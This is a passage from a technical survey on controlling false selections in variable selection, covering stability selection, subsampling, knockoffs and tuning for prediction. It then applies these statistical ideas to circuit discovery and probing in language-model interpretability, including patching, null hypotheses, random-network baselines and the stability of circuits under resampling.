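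Shah and Samworth's *Variable selection with error control* (2011) removes both assumptions by changing what counts as an error. It bounds the expected number of selected variables whose probability of being selected by the lasso from half the data is at most q/p. The derivation is nearly the same. Such a variable, with selection probability r, is selected in both halves with probability r², which is at most r × q/p. The selection probabilities of all the variables add up to q, so the expected number of these variables selected in both halves is at most q²/p, and dividing by 2π − 1 gives the old bound.

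This version holds for any data with independent, identically distributed observations, and even for a single pair of halves, but it counts variables with a low selection probability as errors, whether or not they are useless. It therefore ignores a useless near-copy of a real variable if the copy has a high selection probability, and counts a weak real effect as an error if its probability is low. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) gives two tighter bounds, one assuming that the distribution of selection frequencies has a single peak and the other assuming a more specific shape. With a tighter bound, a researcher can lower π and keep more variables under the same limit on errors.

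The bound on false selections is very loose in the worked example with 100 predictors. With π = 0.9 and q = 8, the bound is 0.8, but a normal approximation puts the true number at about 0.002 and the power for each real effect at about 77%. The Bonferroni test on the same data would make 0.05 false selections with 94% power. Stability selection is more attractive where that test isn't available, as with 4,000 genes and 100 samples.

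Meinshausen and Bühlmann tried such a case. They had measurements of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of a bacterium that produces vitamin B2, and they shuffled the values of all but six genes among the samples so that only those six could be related to the outcome. The cross-validated lasso selected 14 of the shuffled genes. The top four genes by inclusion frequency were all unshuffled. When they also varied each gene's penalty at random from fit to fit, all six unshuffled genes ranked above every shuffled one. They proved that with this extra randomness, stability selection can find the right variables even when a useless variable resembles them too closely for the ordinary lasso to find them.

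With more variables than samples, the whole procedure takes about three times as long as ten-fold cross-validation.

### Why subsamples instead of bootstrap samples

Stability selection draws people without replacement, while the quantile rule draws them with replacement. Meinshausen and Bühlmann expected the two sampling schemes to behave similarly. They do in one respect: estimates from random halves vary around the original estimate about as much as those from full-size bootstrap samples.

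Running a selection procedure on a bootstrap sample as if it were new data gives misleading results. An estimate from a bootstrap sample contains the sampling error of the original data plus a second error of the same size from the resampling, so its variance is twice what the usual formula assumes. Janitza and colleagues showed that a nominal 5% test then rejects a true null hypothesis about 17% of the time (2Φ(−1.96/√2)). An estimate from half the data also has twice the variance of one from the full data, but the formula uses n/2 observations and so gives the correct standard error.

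Rospleszcz, Janitza and Boulesteix (2014), in *Categorical variables with many categories are preferentially selected*, measured how this affects inclusion frequencies. They simulated data on 1,000 people with 17 predictors, and removed predictors one at a time until all the rest were significant at the 5% level. On bootstrap samples, this procedure kept useless numerical predictors about 18% of the time and useless predictors with seven categories about 43% of the time. On subsamples containing 63% of the people, it kept useless predictors of every type about 5% to 6% of the time.

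A stricter threshold can't fully correct the inflated selection frequencies of useless variables, because the inflation depends on the number of categories and can reverse a ranking. In a setting with weak effects, a real predictor with four categories was selected in 40% of bootstrap samples, while useless variables with seven categories were selected in 43%. Subsampling gave the correct order, 12% for the real predictor and about 6% for the useless variables.

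Rospleszcz and colleagues recommend subsamples for this reason. Subsampling loses some power, since each fit uses fewer people. For one moderately strong predictor, the inclusion frequency was 76% on the original samples and 56% on the subsamples.

Their simulations used significance tests, not the lasso, and a procedure that stops after q variables can't select too many. But the proof of the stability selection bound requires two halves of the sample with no one in common, so it doesn't cover bootstrap samples, which overlap. The quantile rule doesn't run a 5% test in each resample, so the 17% figure doesn't apply to it directly.

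### Knockoffs

Stability selection limits the number of false selections, whatever the length of the list. Knockoffs, which Barber and Candès introduced in 2015, control the false discovery rate, the expected share of selections that are false. The researcher constructs a copy of each predictor that has the same correlations with the other predictors as the original does. Because the copy is made without looking at the outcome, it can have no effect of its own. The researcher then runs the lasso on the originals and copies together.

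For each pair, the researcher subtracts the size of the copy's coefficient from the size of the original's. If the original is useless, the difference is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of differences below −T therefore estimates how many useless variables have a difference above T. To hold the false discovery rate at 10%, the researcher takes the smallest T for which

(1 + number of differences at or below −T) / (number at or above T) ≤ 0.1

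and keeps the variables at or above it.

With knockoffs, λ can be chosen by cross-validation without raising the error rate, at least in the version that treats the predictors as random. The error control depends on the symmetry between originals and copies, which tuning λ on the combined data preserves, so a poor λ only reduces power. But the researcher has to know the joint distribution of the predictors well enough to build the copies, and a copy of a highly correlated predictor is often so similar to the original that the lasso can't distinguish them. Because of the 1 in the formula, a 10% target also requires at least ten selections, so the method would usually select nothing in the worked example, which has only five real effects.

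### What happens to the predictions

Replacing cross-validation need not make predictions worse if the replacement also aims at prediction. Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2024), in *Penalized Regression Methods With Modified Cross‐Validation and Bootstrap Tuning*, start from the fact that ten-fold cross-validation fits its models to only 90% of the data. Smaller samples need more shrinkage, so the chosen λ tends to be too large for the full dataset. They tried two remedies:

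- **Bootstrap tuning** fits the model to bootstrap samples at each λ, measures the error on the original data, and takes the λ with the lowest average error.
- **Modified tuning** draws a larger bootstrap sample, so that 90% of it is as large as the original dataset, and cross-validates on that. It repeats this 100 times and picks the λ with the lowest average error.

Both chose a smaller and more stable λ than standard cross-validation, and their predicted risks were better calibrated, meaning they were less often too extreme or too cautious. In the main simulation, with 900 people and 12 predictors, modified tuning gave a well-calibrated model about 65% of the time, compared with 46% for unpenalized logistic regression. Modified tuning also improved calibration on data from heart valve operations, though standard tuning was slightly better at ranking patients by risk.

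Pavlou and colleagues attribute the smaller λ to the larger training sets. Training set size may not fully explain it, because leaving out one person at a time uses nearly all the data for training and still gave a larger λ than their methods. Duplicates probably contribute too, as they did in Janitza and colleagues' simulations. In Pavlou and colleagues' study, the duplicates seem to have offset some excessive shrinkage. In the boosting simulations, with 100 people and at least 200 predictors, a similar bias produced models that were too complex.

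The study didn't examine variable selection, and a smaller λ would usually lead the model to include more useless variables. So these methods can replace cross-validation for prediction, but they move the penalty in the wrong direction for avoiding false selections.

Methods that do limit false selections usually predict somewhat less accurately, but in the worked example a least squares refit recovers most of the lost accuracy, as it did for the Bonferroni threshold. With λ = 0.207, the refit cuts the extra prediction error from 0.21 to about 0.07, compared with 0.05 for the best lasso fit.

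The choice of method therefore depends on which error matters most:

| Goal | Suitable method | Use of cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| Predict new cases | Lasso or ridge with a λ tuned for prediction | Standard choice, but bootstrap tuning can replace it |
| Estimate coefficients with a proven error bound | λ from the multiplier bootstrap | None for linear models, first step only for logistic regression |
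| Hold a per-variable error rate | λ from shuffled outcomes | None |
| Limit the number of false selections | Stability selection on random halves | None |
| Limit the share of false selections | Knockoffs | Optional |
| Rank variables for a follow-up study | Inclusion frequencies from subsamples | None if q is fixed |

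## What would count as a false positive inside a trained network?

In regression, a false positive is a selected variable whose true coefficient is zero. Inside a trained network, the definition depends on the researcher's question, so the same feature can be a correct answer for one researcher and a false positive for another. One may ask where a language model holds a piece of information, such as whether a film review is favourable, while another may ask which components the model relies on to produce its answer.

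### Encoded or used

Researchers often look for information encoded in a network with a sparse probe, a regression that predicts a label from a small number of internal features. The texts are the observations, the features' activations are the predictors, and the label is the outcome. Because this is statistically an ordinary regression, the earlier results about tuning and error rates apply directly.

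In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse probes on 113 binary classification datasets. For each dataset, they took the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty, and chose the penalty on validation data. Choosing the features uses the labels, so a bootstrap or permutation test of the probe has to repeat that step for every resample or permutation. The researchers then asked whether sparse probes would help someone who already had five standard methods and always used whichever did best on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, that person would have picked a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance would have fallen slightly. Sparse probes gave no overall advantage with scarce data, unbalanced classes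 or noisy labels either.

The autoencoders may be part of the problem. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests them on artificial activations built from known features. Logistic regression on the raw activations detected those features with an average F1 score of 0.974, where F1 balances misses against false alarms. The best autoencoder reached about 0.88.

These results concern prediction. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, instead tried to control the false discovery rate by applying knockoffs to the 512 most active of 32,768 features in a small language model. The outcome was the sentiment label of each of 4,096 sentences from film reviews. At a target rate of 10%, the method selected 129 features, and no more than about 13 of them should be false.

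That guarantee requires copies with the same joint distribution as the originals, but Enkhbayar drew the copies from a normal distribution. Autoencoder features are never negative and are often exactly zero. One of the top three was active in only 5% of sentences, so a normal copy of it would have a very different distribution. The actual false discovery rate is therefore uncertain. Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of features carry no relevant signal, but a feature can carry signal and still miss the threshold because the test lacks power.

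Even with a perfect guarantee, "false" here would mean that a feature has no association with the label once the other 511 features are known. This would not show whether the model uses the feature. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Suppose a network holds two copies of the same number and its output depends only on the second copy. A regression of the output on the first copy gives a coefficient of 1, however many prompts we collect, yet changing the first copy does not change the output.

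Guo and colleagues tested how much this matters by setting single autoencoder features to zero in four language models, on simple tasks such as naming a country's language. They compared the resulting change in output with two predictions, one from a linear probe and one from the output's gradient, which is its rate of change as the activation changes. Among features with any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the model, and the probe 17% to 35% of the time.

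The probe did worse than a coin toss partly because it read only the last position in the text. It often predicted no change for features that were active at earlier positions, and Guo and colleagues counted those predictions as wrong. Probes that averaged over positions avoided most of this problem but still overstated the effects overall.

They picked one of their examples, the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", after seeing the results. Removing the top feature in a statistical ranking barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd raised it from 35% to 40%.

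### The effect of one component

For claims about what a model uses, we need a causal definition. Méloux and colleagues define the effect of component e on a prompt x as

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x))

Here x′ is a second prompt that supplies the replacement, Mₑ(x′) is the component's activation on that prompt, and Y(x, m) is the model's output on x when the component's activation is set to m. The last term is therefore the model's output on the normal run.

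The output has to be a single number. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17". The output is the total probability of the endings 42 to 99 minus that of the endings 00 to 41. The replacement activations come from a prompt with the start year 1701, which makes almost every ending possible. If the output is 0.8 normally and 0.7 with one component's activation replaced, that component's effect on this prompt is −0.1.

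The mean effect μₑ is the average of S over a distribution of prompts and replacements. A component could matter for prompts about wars but not weddings, or when the start year changes to 1701 but not to 1739. The claim that such a component has no effect is true or false only for a stated set of prompts and replacements.

### Patching 32,491 connections

Activation patching measures the effect directly:

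1. Run the model on the replacement prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt, but swap in the stored activation for one component.
3. Record the change in output, and average it over many prompts.
4. Keep the component if the average change exceeds a threshold.

GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied language model, has 32,491 connections between its attention heads and other blocks. Testing each one on 1,000 prompts takes over 32 million patched runs, and larger models have more connections and take longer to run.

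Edge attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. For a connection with activation z on the original prompt and z′ on the replacement, the estimated effect is

(z′ − z) · ∇Y

where ∇Y is the gradient of the output with respect to the input of the receiving component, calculated on the original prompt. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates all the gradients together, give a score for every connection.

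The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate from z to z′. Suppose the activation is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the replacement, and that the output equals the activation up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. The output then falls from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the gradient at an activation of 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero.

Hanna and colleagues proposed a version with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts. In this example, five evenly spaced blends give activations of 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the lowest activation and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.2 and the estimate is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. More blends would bring it closer to −1. In tests on six tasks with GPT-2 small, circuits from this version were at least as faithful as those from the simpler one, though exact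 patching sometimes beat both.

The approximation also makes the scores noisier. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of an effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over more prompts reduces this variation but doesn't remove the approximation error, so the average can converge to the wrong value.

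### What corresponds to what

Once every component has a score, the researcher chooses how many to keep and checks the circuit's faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues calculate faithfulness as (m − b′)/(b − b′). Here b is the full model's average output on the original prompts, b′ is its average output on the replacement prompts, and m is the model's output with original activations inside the circuit and replacement activations everywhere else. A value of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's average output.

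The steps resemble a penalized regression, but each counterpart differs in some way.

| Regression | Circuit search | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Prompt and its replacement | Researchers can generate prompts at will, but prompts from one template are not independent |
| Coefficient | Mean effect | Patching measures it by experiment, usually one component at a time |
| Noise | Variation in the effect between prompts | Repeating the same prompt and replacement gives the same effect |
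| Penalty λ | Circuit size | Choosing a smaller circuit doesn't shrink the scores |
| Held-out prediction error | Faithfulness on held-out prompts | The target is the model's own behaviour, including its mistakes |
| Useless variable | Component with no mean effect | Very few components have an effect of exactly zero |

A researcher can use patching to change one of two identical activations and observe how the output changes, whereas no analysis could separate two identical columns in a medical dataset.

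Circuit size doesn't affect the scores, so choosing it avoids the lasso's conflict between selection and shrinkage. Researchers also tend to set circuit size by a target rather than by a minimum. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of models trained on protein sequences, averaged each component's score over 500 pairs of inputs, ranked the components, and searched for the circuit size that reached 85% faithfulness. As with tuning for prediction, reaching the target is no evidence that every component in the circuit is useful, because useless components do little harm to faithfulness.

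Prompts are cheap, but they usually come from templates, such as "The [event] lasted from the year…", with different words filled in. If the effects on two prompts from the same template have correlation r, then k templates with m prompts each are worth only

km / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent prompts. With ten templates, 100 prompts per template and r = 0.2, the 1,000 prompts are worth about 48. (These are invented figures.) An ordinary bootstrap would treat them as 1,000, so its intervals would be more than four times too narrow. Resampling whole templates would be more honest, although ten is a small number to resample. Guo and colleagues, who assume independence between their groups of prompts, leave inference with clusters of templates for future work.

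### Why zero is the wrong null hypothesis

The obvious way to define a false positive is to carry over the null hypothesis from regression, that the component's mean effect is exactly zero. With n independent prompts, the test statistic is the average effect divided by its standard error, which is the same as

√n / (standard deviation ÷ mean)

The table shows how it grows with the number of prompts. Anything above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

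| Standard deviation ÷ mean | 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 63 | 200 |
| 1 | 10 | 32 | 100 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Suppose a model's output is 3 on a typical prompt, and patching one connection lowers it by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01. With 1,000 prompts, the average effect is 3.2 standard errors from zero, so it is statistically significant, but nobody would call that connection part of the mechanism.

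Correcting for multiple tests only delays the problem. A Bonferroni correction for all 32,491 connections raises the cut-off from 1.96 to about 4.8. The negligible connection would then reach significance at about 2,300 prompts instead of 384, and a researcher can generate that many in seconds.

Nearly every connection in a trained network has a real effect, because later components add up the outputs of earlier ones and changing any of them changes the total a little. (An autoencoder feature that is inactive on both prompts is an exception.) So with enough prompts, a test against zero will select almost the whole network while making almost no type I errors. Controlling that error rate therefore rules out almost nothing in a network, whereas it rules out a lot in genetics, where most variants presumably have no detectable relation to a trait.

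The mean can also hide an effect. A component that raises the output by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half has a mean effect of zero, though the model uses it. Averaging the absolute effects solves this, but then the average is zero only if the effect is zero on every prompt, which makes the null hypothesis even less realistic.

### Requiring a minimum effect

A better null hypothesis is that a component's effect is no larger than some minimum, μ₀. Adding prompts then makes components with effects above μ₀ easier to detect and those with effects below it less likely to pass the test.

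Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, develops this for patching. The score is the share of the normal behaviour that returns when a researcher copies a component's activation from the original prompt into a run on the replacement prompt, with values below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. Asiaee certifies a component when the lower confidence limit for its mean score is at least μ₀. The simplest interval extends

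√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

on each side of the average, where δ is the permitted error probability. For a 95% interval of ±0.05, this takes 738 independent tests, however variable the effect is. Covering all 32,491 connections of GPT-2 small at once, with a Bonferroni correction, takes about 2,800 tests per connection.

Repeatedly checking the results and stopping when they look good enough would invalidate an ordinary interval, so Asiaee also gives wider intervals that stay valid when researchers do this. A version that adapts to the variance of the scores needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

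Setting negative scores to zero raises a component's average score, which matters when choosing the minimum, μ₀. If a component's true scores vary symmetrically around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average becomes about 0.04. A μ₀ below 0.04 would certify this component even though its mean effect is zero.

There is no statistical formula for the right minimum contribution. A researcher might keep only connections that each account for at least 1% of the behaviour, but this rule would drop a thousand connections that each contribute 0.1%, even though they could matter together.

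### Comparing with random circuits

Another option is to test whether the selected components do more than randomly chosen ones from the same network. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) did this for whole circuits, two that programmers had built into a model by hand and four that researchers had found in trained models. The trained models' tasks were to continue a repeated sequence (induction), name the next variable in a program's documentation (docstring), identify who received something (indirect object), and complete a span of years (greater-than).

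Three of their tests are deliberately strict:

| Test | What a perfect circuit would do | Circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Outscore the full model about as often as the full model outscores it | Both hand-built ones |
| Independence | Leave the rest of the model with no information about the task | Both hand-built ones, induction |
| Minimality | Contain no unnecessary connection | Both hand-built ones, induction, docstring |

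The minimality test compares each connection in the circuit with random ones. Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one connection from that path, and recorded how much the score changed. They repeated this at least 1,000 times to get a reference distribution for connections that presumably don't matter. They called a circuit connection unnecessary if they could reject the hypothesis that removing it changed the score more than at least 90% of the reference removals did.

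The Bonferroni correction in this test protects against wrongly calling a connection unnecessary, but it makes wrongly included connections harder to detect in larger circuits, where the cut-off for each connection is stricter. The equivalence and independence tests also pass a circuit when they find no problem, so using too few prompts can produce a pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often these two tests miss a real failure.

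The docstring circuit passed the minimality test, yet Shi and colleagues could remove a few of its connections without affecting its faithfulness. The test was too easy because random connections in that small model had practically no effect. It was again comparing effects with zero, so almost any effect looked large. The problem was bigger in two other circuits. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the indirect-object circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

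Shi and colleagues also have a more lenient test, which a circuit passes if it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits of a chosen size. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits passed even against random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. Passing is easier than that figure suggests, because a random circuit that large can still lack connections the task needs. If a task needs 100 particular connections, a random circuit that includes each connection with probability 90% contains all of them only 0.003% of the time.

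Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders while keeping some of their parts at, or close to, random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.69 on sparse probing and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits to the model's behaviour, while fully trained ones scored 0.72 on both. A good score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's real features.

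The comparison is a little unfair to the trained autoencoders, though. In one of the three baselines, each feature direction could turn up to 37 degrees from its random start. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so a 37-degree turn leaves room for a lot of learning.

### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many places in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some of them seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because its methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

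Some of these findings are as easy to remove as the salmon's. In a randomly initialised copy of the language model BERT, several internal directions correlated with the sentiment of 300 film reviews at the 5% level, and a correction for multiple tests should remove them. It won't remove a result that is far too strong to be chance but appears in random networks as well. For that, the paper proposes a different test:

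1. Run the full analysis on the trained network and record a score, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Randomise the network's weights, run the same analysis, and record the score. Do this B times.
3. Calculate the p-value as (1 + the number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

Comparing probes on a trained BERT with probes on 100 random networks changed the conclusions of some standard probing experiments. Sentiment probes beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they were not significantly better than probes on random networks at any layer. Part-of-speech probes were significantly better only at the middle layers. Probes on random networks can do well because the words themselves carry much of the information, and a random network preserves a good deal of it.

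A third experiment kept the trained word representations and randomised only the layers above them. Before the first layer, a probe could predict a place's location from its name with an R² of about 0.45. This fell to about 0.38 by the last random layer, while the last trained layers did clearly better than the random ones. So the trained layers seem to add some geographic information, although much of what the probe finds was already in the word representations.

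Random networks are a good null hypothesis for testing whether training produced a structure. They are less useful for deciding which components to keep, because the test gives one p-value for the whole analysis. A circuit could easily outperform every circuit from a random network even if half its components were unnecessary, as they were in the greater-than circuit.

Some problems remain under any null hypothesis. In the paper's example, a network has two internal nodes that both copy the input, and its output is on if either node is on. A circuit with either node alone, or with both, reproduces the output perfectly. More prompts can't show which circuit is right, but forcing one node on while the input is off can, because the full network then switches its output on and a circuit without that node doesn't.

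### Correcting for thousands of components

In *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a review of open problems, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) liken the search for circuits to variable selection and suggest that statisticians develop "multiple hypothesis testing frameworks for circuit validation when screening thousands of neurons". Standard corrections would already provide part of such a framework, given a sensible null hypothesis. If each component has a valid p-value for the hypothesis that its effect is at most μ₀, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can limit the expected share of selected components whose effects are at most μ₀. Components in one network are not independent, so this guarantee may require a stricter version of the procedure.

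The correction should also require a much smaller sample than it does in genetics. If a component's mean effect is twice the minimum and its standard deviation equals that mean, then by a normal approximation, about 120 independent prompts give an 80% chance of detecting it after a Bonferroni correction for 32,491 connections. The earlier genetic example required roughly 1,400 people for the same power.

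Prompts from the same template are not independent of each other. If their correlation is 0.2 and there are ten templates, the formula above gives at most 50 independent prompts, even with a million prompts per template. A researcher in that position needs more templates, which are harder to generate automatically than more names and dates.

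## What happens when the search for a circuit is repeated on resampled prompts?

A regression analyst can refit a model on resampled patients to see whether the same variables come back. Méloux and colleagues did the same with circuits, repeating the whole search on resampled prompts. They studied GPT-2 small and Meta's newer, larger Llama-3.2-1B, with and without fine-tuning to follow instructions. They used the greater-than and indirect-object tasks, plus a subject–verb agreement task in which the model is given a phrase such as "The worker" or "The workers" and has to continue with a matching verb.

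Each search went roughly as follows:

1. Score every connection with edge attribution patching, using the version with integrated gradients, and combine the scores over all the prompts.
2. Take the 30 connections with the largest absolute scores.
3. If these contain no path from the model's input to its output, add the next-highest connections until they do, up to a limit of 2,000.
4. Drop any connection that isn't part of such a path. The rest is the circuit.

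The search stops as soon as the connections join up, so it doesn't ensure that the circuit behaves like the full model. Méloux and colleagues checked whether it does by separately measuring the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model make different predictions.

They obtained the prompts in three ways: bootstrapping one dataset, generating entirely new datasets, and paraphrasing. The table gives the mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits. The first column of figures covers eight combinations of model and task. The other two columns average the detailed results over only five of these, because the paraphrases don't cover the rest.

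| Source of prompts | Overlap, all combinations | Overlap, same five | Circuit error, same five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The Jaccard index understates how much two circuits overlap. Two circuits of equal size with an index of J share 2J/(1 + J) of their connections, so 0.561 corresponds to about 72% and 0.790 to about 88%. Two random sets of 20 connections out of GPT-2's 32,491 would hardly ever share even one. The overlap is therefore far above chance, though the search doesn't find the same circuit every time.

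Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report the average Jaccard index under the bootstrap and how much the circuit error varies. The index means little without the size of the circuit. The highest of the eight bootstrap figures is a perfect 1.00, for GPT-2 on subject–verb agreement, but that circuit has only one connection. The other seven figures average 0.50. A high index also doesn't show that the error rate is low, since a search that made the same mistake every time would score 1.

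### How a cut-off magnifies small changes

In an invented example, a search finds ten connections with scores far above the cut-off and another 20 with scores so close to it that each is included half the time. Each circuit then has about 20 connections. Two circuits share the ten strong connections and, on average, five of the borderline ones, and together they contain about 25, so their Jaccard index is about 15/25 = 0.6. This is close to the bootstrap result, even though the scores changed only slightly. The two circuits would probably also be about equally faithful, because the connections that differ have nearly equal scores.

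Requiring a connected circuit can make this worse. If an attention head's only selected connection to the output drops just below the cut-off, everything that reached the output through that head is removed too.

Méloux and colleagues also varied the resampling, the scoring and the selection rule together, producing 330 circuits in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any circuit, and the selection from those 464 varied widely between circuits. About half of them appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, and just seven appeared in more than 80%.

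The cut-off can change a circuit even when the scores stay the same. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, calculated one set of scores per prompt and applied nine combinations of cut-offs, some strict for components and lenient for connections, others the reverse. The average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 in Llama-3.2-1B. Parekh chose the combinations to differ, so two researchers' circuits would probably overlap more than this in practice.

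Parekh then kept only the connections that were selected under every combination of settings. This method is modelled on stability selection but varies the settings instead of the data. Parekh notes that, as a result, the inclusion frequencies come with no guarantee about false selections. The remaining components seem to matter. Swapping their activations moved the output 57% as far as swapping those of every component selected at any cut-off, while swapping those of random components moved it 20% as far. But in another of Parekh's analyses, a connection's inclusion frequency had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the estimated effect of removing it.

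### Changing the method

Some changes to the search method reduced the overlap between circuits to below 0.1. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues compared the circuit from each variant of the search with the median circuit, the one most typical of all the variants. On the greater-than task, using the median score over prompts instead of the sum produced a circuit with an overlap index of 0.086. The two circuits had 10 and 28 connections and shared three. Both disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so neither is preferable on the basis of error.

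The lowest overlap, 0.071, comes from the indirect-object task, where a circuit of six connections and a circuit of nine shared only one connection. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on more than two thirds of the prompts, so there is little reason to ask which one is right.

Differences in size account for part of the low overlap, because a circuit of 10 connections can't have an index above 0.36 with one of 28. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) allows for this by comparing circuits of the same size. Across a range of defensible choices about scoring, prompts and replacement activations, the circuits had an instability score of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of equal size. This is a modest improvement on chance, and it comes from a single model and task.

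### Why did the bootstrap look worse than new data?

Surprisingly, resampling one dataset changed the circuits more than replacing the dataset. An average over n prompts varies about as much between bootstrap samples as between fresh datasets of n prompts, so the circuits should overlap to a similar degree in both cases. This holds for a simple average even though a bootstrap sample omits some prompts and repeats others.

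One possible explanation is that the new datasets were larger. Four times as many prompts would halve the random variation in the scores. Méloux and colleagues do not report the sizes, so readers cannot check this from the paper.

The circuit errors suggest another explanation. The next table gives them for the indirect-object task, along with the errors from a single search on the original dataset.

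| Model | Error, original dataset | Error, bootstrap | Error, new datasets | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruction-tuned | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.76 |

The bootstrap hardly changed the error, which was already high on the original dataset. That dataset came from Hanna and colleagues, while the new datasets came from a prompt generator written for an earlier study. The comparison therefore seems to mix differences in the resampling method with differences in the kind of prompt.

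Subject–verb agreement is a useful check because Méloux and colleagues mention only one generator for it. On this task, the errors of the two Llama models barely differ between the bootstrap and the new datasets, and the gap in overlap is smaller (0.66 with the bootstrap against 0.80 with new datasets, and 0.69 against 0.77). The greater-than task fits less well, because overlap in the base Llama model rises from 0.42 with the bootstrap to 0.74 with new datasets, although the errors are again similar. Different prompts could still explain that rise if the original ones leave more connections near the cut-off, but a difference in size could also explain it.

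Méloux and colleagues interpret the low bootstrap figure as a sign that the method is highly sensitive to its sample. They may be right, but bootstrapping one of the generated datasets would be a fairer test. Until someone does this, 0.561 is best treated as a result about those particular datasets, and the gap between it and 0.790 shouldn't count as evidence against the bootstrap.

### Better scores, and different templates

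In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) drew four sets of 1,000 prompts for each task, without replacement, from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the circuits found on each set. They also separated the prompt templates and tried a different way of scoring connections.

Integrated gradients averages the gradient over blends of the two prompts and multiplies that average by the total change in activation. Suppose an activation stays at 0 for the first half of the blending and then rises steadily to 1, and the output is the square of the activation. The output changes by 1, but integrated gradients gives 0.5, because the gradient is 0 in the first half and averages 1 in the second. Wu and colleagues' score, conductance, instead multiplies each gradient by the change in activation at that step. The first half then adds nothing, because the activation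 didn't change, and the score is 1, which equals the change in output.

Wu and colleagues proved that conductance ranks connections by their true effects whenever the output is a sum of separate branches, and that integrated gradients can get the order wrong. In their tests on four models, circuits found on resampled prompts overlapped at least as much with conductance as with integrated gradients, and were about as faithful. So some of the instability comes from the scoring method and can be reduced without more prompts.

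The differences between templates were much harder to remove. When Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in GPT-2 small, the subject–verb agreement prompts fell into two groups of templates. Circuits overlapped a lot within each group but hardly at all between groups. Averaging scores over both groups would give a circuit that belongs to neither. That circuit could still look stable under bootstrapping, because every resample would contain a similar mixture of the two groups.

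Averaging over wordings may also explain why paraphrased prompts gave such high overlap in Méloux and colleagues' study. If each paraphrased dataset contained a similar mixture of wordings, the averages would agree even though individual wordings used different circuits.

Training a model with most of its weights fixed at zero tends to produce smaller circuits, but it didn't help much. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in these sparse models, but so did circuits for different tasks. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because a task can be worded in endless ways. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a few simple tasks and small models. It seems safe to conclude only that a circuit found with one set of templates needs testing on others before anyone calls it the circuit for the task.

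How much instability matters also depends on what the circuit is for. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to compute a steering vector, a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. On two resamples of the examples, which is very few, the circuits' connections had a Jaccard index of 0.58 for sycophancy and 0.77 for the other behaviour tested. The steering vectors were still very similar, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction), and they changed the model's behaviour by about the same amount. The vector averages many features, so swapping a few of them hardly changes it. The instability is therefore acceptable to someone who only wants the steering vector, but not to someone who wants to name the connections responsible.

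### Selecting connections with a bootstrap interval

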